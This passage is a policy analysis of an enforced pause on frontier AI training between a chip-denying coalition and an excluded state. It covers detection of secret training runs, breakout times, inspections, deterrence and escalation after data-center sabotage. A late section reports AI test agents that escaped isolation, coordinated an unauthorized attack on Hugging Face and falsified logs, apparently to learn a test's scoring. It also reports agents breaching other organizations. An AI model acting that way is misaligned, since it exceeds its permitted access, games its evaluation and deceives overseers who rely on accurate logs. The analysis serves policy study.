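Poor observation leads to false positives and false negatives. In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud service. American officials might then order sabotage and provoke retaliation. In a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence before anyone responds.

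Fear of a false negative pushes governments to strike early on weak evidence, as Mazarr also warned, and this makes false positives more likely. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if its rival suspects it of a breakthrough, and so considers attacking first. In an enforced pause, the excluded state would fear the coalition's next model, while the coalition would fear an attack on its data centers.

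How a government interprets a warning sign depends heavily on what it already believes. Suppose that suspicious activity, such as new construction and a jump in power use, accompanies 80 percent of secret training restarts but also 20 percent of ordinary business expansions. A government that thought a restart was 5 percent likely would raise its estimate to about 17 percent after seeing the activity, and would probably wait. A government that started at 30 percent would reach 63 percent and might attack, though it would be wrong more than a third of the time. An excluded state would probably start above 5 percent, because the coalition has just cut it off from chips.

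### What a ban on large training runs makes clearer

In a one-sided pause, the excluded state would face all the problems Arnold describes, because it would have to judge how close the coalition was to superintelligence. Its task would be easier in a two-sided pause, because it would only have to judge whether a large training run was under way.

Of the conditions for a red line in Abecassis's MIRI essay, the one that a ban on large training runs meets best is clear communication. The limit can be stated as a number, which leaves less room for argument than a threat against "destabilizing" AI projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers would need approval for runs between 10²²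 and 10²⁴, and could go on running existing models. An excluded state could adopt the same limit as its own red line without signing anything.

The ban on large training runs is less effective at stopping a rival from improving its AI within the rules. Developers can improve an existing model without another large run, for example by letting it reason for longer before it answers, and better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. The draft treaty therefore restricts research too, and would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. An excluded state would find secret work on algorithms even harder to detect than secret training.

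Monitoring is the hardest condition to meet. The coalition's chips would still be serving customers, and a busy data center uses power and gives off heat whether it is training models or running them for customers.

Training leaves a trace in a site's power use. During a typical run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm that is usually absent when chips are serving customers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm. In simulations, the method detected undisguised training in at least 96 percent of five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1 percent of samples without training. Against the most effective disguise tested, it still caught 87 percent of runs within a day. In a small test, that disguise also nearly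 doubled the computing needed for training.

These results come from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that some ordinary work, such as processing large batches of requests, might set off the alarm. Even so, a test of this quality would change how the suspicious government in the earlier example behaved. If the test caught 87 percent of restarts and gave a false alarm in 1 percent of other cases, an alarm would raise the government's suspicion from 5 percent to 82 percent, rather than to 17 percent. But the method needs a meter at the site that takes at least two readings a second, which a satellite cannot provide.

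### How quickly the coalition could finish a model

The excluded state would also have to detect a restart early enough to act. Breakout time sets the limit, and a simple division gives a rough figure for it:

$$\text{breakout time} = \frac{\text{operations in the run}}{\text{chips} \times \text{operations per chip per second}}$$

Suppose a new frontier model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and each chip performs an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of the H100's peak speed. With 100,000 chips, the run takes about 145 days. With 500,000, it takes about 29 days.

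The calculation assumes that the chips are already connected well enough to work on one run, that they all work on it without interruption, and that the data and code are ready. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the real breakout time would be longer. The refining and testing that follow the main run, which the calculation leaves out, would also lengthen it, while newer and faster chips would shorten it.

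Gains in efficiency could shorten it much more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. The coalition might also keep buying chips for its customers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that computing power doubles every six months during a pause, which would give the coalition four times as much after a year.

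| Days to finish the run | Starting with 100,000 chips | Starting with 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 145 | 29 |
| After one year of efficiency gains | 48 | 10 |
| After two years of efficiency gains | 16 | 3 |
| After one year of efficiency gains and chip growth | 12 | 2 |

Efficiency might improve more slowly in a real pause, since researchers could not try their ideas in large runs, but it might also improve faster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) reports estimates of the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. After one year at the top of that range, 100,000 chips could finish the run in about two and a half days. The figures are for a model as capable as the original 5 × 10²⁶ operations would have produced, and a more capable model would take longer.

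The excluded state has to detect the training run, decide what to do and act before the run ends. If its spies took two weeks to notice a 29-day run and its leaders took two more to decide, one day would remain for the attack. After that, the developers could copy the finished model to other sites, and destroying the data center would no longer stop anyone from using the model.

A low limit on training would give an excluded state time to respond to a violation, provided it had a meter on site. A run on 100,000 chips would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, but would take another 144 days to reach 5 × 10²⁶. Without a meter, the state might not learn of the run until it was nearly over.

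Gan argues that agreements to pause "have a clock". In his model, two rivals pause with the follower six months behind. The follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch the leader, but only 8.6 months if it began a year into the pause and 5.7 if it began after two years, because both sides keep adding computing power. Chip denial would slow this buildup in the excluded state but not in the coalition. To stop the clock on its side, the coalition would have to limit its own chip purchases as well as its training.

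### Why an excluded state would see the least

States can learn about each other's computing from satellites, spies and public records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* adds infrared images and suppliers' documents to the list. These methods are good at finding hidden data centers, but in a two-sided pause the excluded state would already know where most of the coalition's large data centers were. It would want to know what the chips inside were doing.

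An excluded state could learn little about this from outside observation. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), such observation can show the broad shape of a rival's activity, such as its investment in chips and power, but not reliably the computations themselves. A state needs the other side's cooperation to check those. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would provide that cooperation to members by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, but its main tool for dealing with states outside the agreement is export controls. An excluded state would therefore have no inspectors during an enforced pause, even though it would have the strongest motive to watch the coalition.

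Spies could make up some of the difference. Arnold, like Hendrycks, thinks China has an easier task than the United States, partly because China's government has fewer legal limits on its own counterintelligence. Staff might also talk, since restarting a frontier project would involve many people. But a coalition worried about sabotage would probably tighten security, and chip denial would cut some of the commercial ties through which outsiders now learn about American data centers. A government that learned of a restart from a spy might be unable to prove it to third countries without exposing the source, and would then have to attack without showing them its evidence.

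### What the coalition would give away by opening its doors

Admitting inspectors from the excluded state would address much of this. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that doing so would be fairly simple. Inspectors with access to a company's internal logs, staff and hardware could make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws three warnings from the history of arms control. First, the access that shows whether a state is complying also reveals its secrets. Second, better tools for analyzing the results improve spying as well as monitoring, so even a record of when chips were busy might reveal a lab's schedule. Third, how much certainty is enough is a political choice that no instrument can settle.

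The main example is the nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over on-site inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind for which inspections were most needed.

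Neither three nor seven visits a year would be enough if the breakout time were short. Evenly spaced, three visits leave gaps of about four months, and seven leave gaps of 52 days. The coalition could complete a 29-day run undetected in either gap, unless inspectors could also check reliable records of what the chips had been doing. Monitoring would have to be almost continuous. Daley similarly says that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a run only after the model has been trained and copied.

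He thinks the three problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads governments to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubt, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more access. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, already offers a version of this opposition, claiming that China favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat while Americans obey the rules. Chinese leaders would have little need to inspect American data centers if they believed Americans would obey, but they are unlikely to take that on trust.

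Daley considers two rivals that both keep developing AI and want warning of each other's large training runs. An enforced pause makes the bargain more lopsided. The coalition would be showing its data centers to a state that had threatened to sabotage them, and an inspector who can confirm that a site is idle can also learn how to damage it. The excluded state would have few large data centers to open in return, but it could offer inspections of its chip factories and any stocks of smuggled chips, which the coalition would badly want to see.

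Whether the coalition would accept monitoring also depends on the type of pause. Daley expects a leader to refuse monitoring if it believes its advantage could become decisive, and a coalition in a one-sided pause might well believe this. In a two-sided pause, the coalition has given up that advantage, at least for now, and has more to gain from proving that it has stopped training.

The coalition could try to prove that it had stopped training without letting rival inspectors roam its data centers. Daley proposes "filterability", which means designing the monitoring to reveal whether a state has complied and as little else as possible, with records that let the inspected state check what left the building. For example, a neutral body might install power meters that report only whether they have detected training. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees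 (2025)* suggests that special chips could keep an account of nearly all the significant work in a data center, which would support a claim that no large forbidden training run had taken place there.

None of these verification methods is ready for use between hostile states. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Little of that effort is under way, though IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. More broadly, Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and that independent inspection has been declining for decades.

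Barnett suggests a cruder method that is available sooner: as a last resort, states could switch off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. The coalition would lose the income from those chips, but it would not have to disclose what its other chips were doing. If it disconnected 400,000 of 500,000 chips, the breakout time in the first example would rise from 29 days to 145. Military data centers would remain a problem, since Barnett expects some governments to refuse access to them, and an excluded state would assume that a secret restart would happen there.

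### Whether a vague red line can still deter

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence requires a precise red line announced in advance. They point out that laws often require people to act "reasonably" without defining the word, and still influence what people do. They add that tax law, which mostly avoids such undefined terms, is especially fragile.

An excluded state might benefit from keeping its threat somewhat vague. If it threatened to respond only to training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the coalition could stay just below that number or focus on refining its existing models. A warning against any serious attempt to resume frontier development would leave the coalition no obviously safe way to proceed.

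But a state can be vague about its red line only if it can tell when a rival has gone well past it. A court hears evidence before it applies the word "reasonable," and in Hendrycks and Khoja's example of cyber deterrence, a government whose power grid has failed knows that something has happened. An excluded state might look at a data center that had restarted training and see nothing unusual. The two examples show that deterrence can survive an imprecise threat, but they don't answer Arnold's objection about poor evidence.

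Detection can deter cheating even if it is unreliable. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, a country gets 2.5 by keeping the pause, 3.2 by cheating undetected, and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and resumes the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. An excluded state cannot resume a race without chips, so it would have to rely on sabotage. If sabotage were a milder penalty that left the cheating coalition with 2.0, the chance of detection would have to be at least 58 percent. The coalition would not know how much the excluded state's spies could see, which might make it more cautious than the true odds justified.

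An excluded state with limited information about the coalition's training might still deter it from cheating, but would have difficulty confirming that it had complied. A coalition that intended to comply would gain nothing from the state's uncertainty, and would risk losing a data center to sabotage prompted by a false alarm. It therefore has its own reason to offer inspections, even to a state it has excluded.

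## Would a conflict over data centers stay limited?

A coalition that lost a data center to an attack by an excluded state could accept the loss, attack that state's AI facilities, attack something else, offer the state chips, or end its own pause on frontier training. No known attack on a data center has aimed to stop a training run, so the evidence on these responses comes from other conflicts and from war games.

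### What the coalition might do

Governments sometimes choose not to retaliate even after a bombing raid. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished nuclear reactor that Syria had built in secret. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, and Syria, which denied that the building was a reactor, did not retaliate. Israeli planners had expected that their silence would let President Bashar al-Assad avoid choosing between war and humiliation. After covert sabotage, a coalition could save face in a similar way by blaming a technical fault, but it could hardly do so after a missile strike on American soil.

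Mazarr wants the United States to be resilient enough to absorb an attack, but also to keep many different ways to retaliate so that no attacker expects to go unpunished. These aims can conflict, because if a government absorbs one attack to avoid escalation, the attacker may expect it to do the same next time.

Retaliating in kind would be difficult because chip denial would leave the excluded state with few AI facilities to hit. Iran faced a similar problem after Stuxnet, since it could not damage an American enrichment program in the same way. American officials blamed Iran for later cyberattacks that disrupted the websites of American banks and for one that wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. The exchange of cyberattacks spread to different targets and a third country without becoming a war, and a coalition might respond to covert sabotage in much the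 same way.

The coalition might instead offer chips. The United States has bargained over its export controls before. In November 2025 it put a one-year hold on a rule that extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, while China suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. But the United States was responding to trade pressure then, and supplying chips after an attack would show other states denied chips that attacks work.

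A coalition that wanted to settle might therefore hide or delay its concession. President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. Large chip shipments would be harder to hide, because companies report their sales and legislators watch export licenses. The coalition would more likely agree to the shipments months later, as part of a broader settlement that it could present as its own idea.

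The coalition's last option is to end its own pause on training. The closest precedent is the informal halt to nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The precedent fits only in part, because the United States was responding to a rival that had resumed testing. An excluded state without chips could not restart training, so its attack would give the coalition a grievance without creating a new competitor.

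Leaders who already believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage might use the attack to argue for a restart anyway. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar tendency in Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise that simulates a meeting of senior American officials. Players who saw an advantage in moving first wanted a more aggressive response.

### How the United States answers cyberattacks

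American policy leaves open a military response to a severe cyberattack. In 2011 the Obama administration said it would respond to hostile acts in cyberspace as it would to any other threat, and reserved the right to use military force. The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure. The review does not name cyberattacks in its definition of such attacks, but it lists cyber among the non-nuclear strategic threats facing the country.

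The Biden administration's 2022 review used narrower language. It called deterring nuclear attack the fundamental role of nuclear weapons, but also kept them to deter a small range of other attacks with very serious consequences. It was still the latest published review when Trump returned to office in 2025. Neither review set a threshold in deaths or dollars, so a state denied chips could not be sure how much sabotage would risk a nuclear response.

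In practice, governments have answered major cyber operations with much less than force:

| Operation | Government blamed | Effect | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | North Korea | Destroyed data and leaked private messages | US sanctions |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia | About $10 billion in damage worldwide | Sanctions and criminal charges |
| SolarWinds, disclosed in 2020 | Russia | Let spies into several US government agencies | Sanctions and the expulsion of ten diplomats |
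| Albanian government systems, 2022 | Iran | Disrupted public services | Albania cut diplomatic relations |
| Volt Typhoon, disclosed in 2023 | China | Gave hackers access to US infrastructure networks | Public warnings and removal of malware from hacked routers |

There have been exceptions. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

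Public opinion may help explain the restraint. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider report survey experiments in which Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack, even when both did the same damage. This finding and the past restraint are both consistent with Stokes's view that cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

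The record is a less certain guide to sabotage of a frontier data center. Most of these operations stole information or caused temporary disruption, and none destroyed anything that American leaders considered vital to the balance of power. Governments also tend to choose operations they expect to get away with, so the record includes few attempts near the limit of what a rival would tolerate.

A single act of covert sabotage would probably delay the coalition by a few months at most, so an excluded state that wanted a longer delay would have to keep attacking. NATO leaders declared in 2021 that a series of significant cyberattacks could, in some circumstances, amount to an armed attack. The coalition might therefore tolerate the first few incidents and respond with force to a later one, even if it was no worse.

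### What players did in war games

RAND has also tested how Americans might respond to a cyberattack of unknown origin. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts.

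In the first of two turns, a cyberattack hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack would be an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI system had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

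The players recognized that they could not mobilize against China while asking for its help. But they also feared further attacks, and this uncertainty made them favor more aggressive and preventive measures. In the second turn, set one week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A government that had spent that week preparing to confront China would have alienated the country whose help it now needed.

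Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyber defenses of infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centers that intruders might have compromised. Isolating data centers would harm a coalition if they were the target, because it would interrupt the work that the saboteur wanted to stop.

The players were more willing to escalate than governments have been after real cyberattacks, probably in part because the simulated attack killed people and threatened to continue. An attack that quietly ruined a training run would create less pressure to retaliate, though players might have been less restrained if they had believed the run would decide who dominated the world.

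The tabletop games in Abecassis's MIRI essay had a milder result. Covert sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either, which he calls a stable dynamic. This suggests that rivals can trade covert attacks without starting a war, but each side in those games had its own project to protect. A state denied chips would have less reason to show restraint. Abecassis also asks why no one has yet observed threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. Games in which players use sabotage freely may exaggerate how readily governments would use it.

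Exercises like these help find gaps in a government's plans. Robot Insurgency shows that experienced people may prefer incompatible responses to the same damage, depending on who they think caused it, but not how likely any response is. The players' decisions had no real consequences, and the designers chose how much damage the attack did and who was responsible. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise could not test whether China would back down or retaliate. Smith and colleagues designed it to identify issues and missing capabilities, and say that judging which policies work best would take many more runs.

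### A data center on allied soil

The location of an attack would help determine which governments had to respond. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that data centers may increasingly draw the attention of adversaries who want to harm their rivals. An attack on a data center that an American company built abroad would destroy American property on another country's territory. The host government and the U.S. government may then disagree about how to respond.

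Treaty obligations vary across a possible coalition. Britain belongs to NATO, and Japan and South Korea have defense treaties with the United States. India, which also signed the Pax Silica declaration, has no such treaty. Under NATO's Article 5, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Even so, each member may take whatever action it considers necessary, which need not be military. NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

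The obligation is even less clear for cyberattacks. NATO leaders agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, but that they would decide case by case. After an Iranian cyberattack in 2022, Albania considered asking its allies to invoke the article but chose not to. A country hosting a sabotaged data center might make the same choice, especially if the main victims were a foreign company and its customers.

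A missile strike would be harder to ignore, but the host and the United States would face different risks. The host would expect to be hit next and might press for restraint, while Washington might want to retaliate to protect its sites in other countries. If the host refused to let American forces use its bases, the United States would have to retaliate without the host's support or not at all. Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites did not test how the two governments would respond to a strike in peacetime, because the United States was already at war with Iran.

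An excluded state might see a rival's overseas data centers as safer targets. Some would be within range of short-range missiles and drones, which are less likely than a long-range missile to look like the start of a nuclear war. The lower risk of escalation would also make an attack more tempting. A coalition that placed its largest training sites abroad would expose them to this greater risk of attack.

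The members could reduce the doubt by announcing in advance that they would treat an attack on any frontier data center as an attack on them all. The excluded state could then no longer count on dividing them. But a small drone strike on one building would test the whole coalition, and members without such sites might not want the risk.

### Sabotage or a runaway system

Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, and events in 2026 made that harder. The clearest case is the July attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on August 26. It reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorized. About 700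 of them joined the attack.

A coordinated effort by hundreds of agents could easily look like a government operation to an outsider. The agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026). METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked. A victim would be unlikely to guess that motive and might suspect a spy agency or a criminal gang instead.

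The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations in tests dating back to April. A government under pressure to answer an attack on a data center might respond before the source was identified.

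In another incident involving a runaway agent, Australia said later in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached its government health data portal, VOA reports. Australia is a close American ally, but if the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry's computers during an enforced pause, China might have concluded that the coalition was using AI to attack it. Its leaders would already distrust the coalition for cutting off their chip supply.

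An excluded state could also exploit this confusion to disguise an attack as the work of an escaped system, or at least to deny responsibility more plausibly. The coalition would then have a reason to hold back, because retaliating against the wrong country could start a war over an accident. If wrongly retaliating would be five times as harmful as leaving a real attack unanswered, the coalition should retaliate only if it is more than 83 percent sure that the state was responsible.

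That caution makes a conflict more likely to stay limited after one ambiguous intrusion, but it also weakens the threat of retaliation. A coalition that expected this weakening might lower its standard of proof, or announce that it would hold a state responsible for any attack by AI running on computers in that state's territory. The latter policy would be hard to defend after American companies' AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems.

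AI could cause mistakes in the investigation as well. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The analyst's report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted faster ways to analyze AI and trace attacks, but faster analysis would help only if officials checked the results before acting on them.

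In the Hugging Face case, the best evidence was inside the developer's systems. METR could examine what the agents had written and how they had reasoned. An excluded state accused of sabotage might be able to prove its innocence with similar records, but showing them to the coalition would reveal how its AI worked. The coalition would face the same problem if one of its agents attacked the excluded state.

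### The US–China incident channel

A direct line between governments could help them resolve such a case. On September 25, 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would create a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", its new term for AI. The Chinese government confirmed the plan the next day but kept the term "AI", as the two statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. Both governments also agreed to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits.

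When it announced the channel, the White House did not name the agencies that would run it or the incidents that would require its use, according to the news site Arab48. It also did not give a starting date or say what information the two sides would share, the Greek technology site InfoCom reported.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that for a channel to work, both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on when to notify each other, and probably assign technical staff. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA he expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut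 down a hospital.

These thresholds might miss early signs of sabotage at a data center. A failed training run harms nobody physically, and its owner might not want to admit that someone interfered with it. Under Chan's narrower standard, the two governments might not speak until the sabotage became much more serious.

The channel's intended scope may also leave out deliberate sabotage by a government. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned out-of-control agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as subjects for it, according to Arab48. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents could include deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents. A state that had secretly sabotaged a data center would have reason to use the channel to blame an accident.

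A denial without evidence would therefore do little to convince the other side. The accused state could offer records of the agent's activity, shut it down while the other side watched, or help repair the damage. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful when tensions were high, but would last only if both sides protected the sensitive information they shared. Chip denial would make both sides more careful about what they revealed.

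The two governments also have a poor record of talking during a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the present relationship allows. An enforced pause would strain that relationship further.

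In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, call for the United States and China to start talking regularly before an emergency. During a pause, the coalition could send the excluded state routine notices about new construction or a planned jump in a data center's power use. The excluded state could check each notice against its own later satellite images and learn how far to trust the next one.
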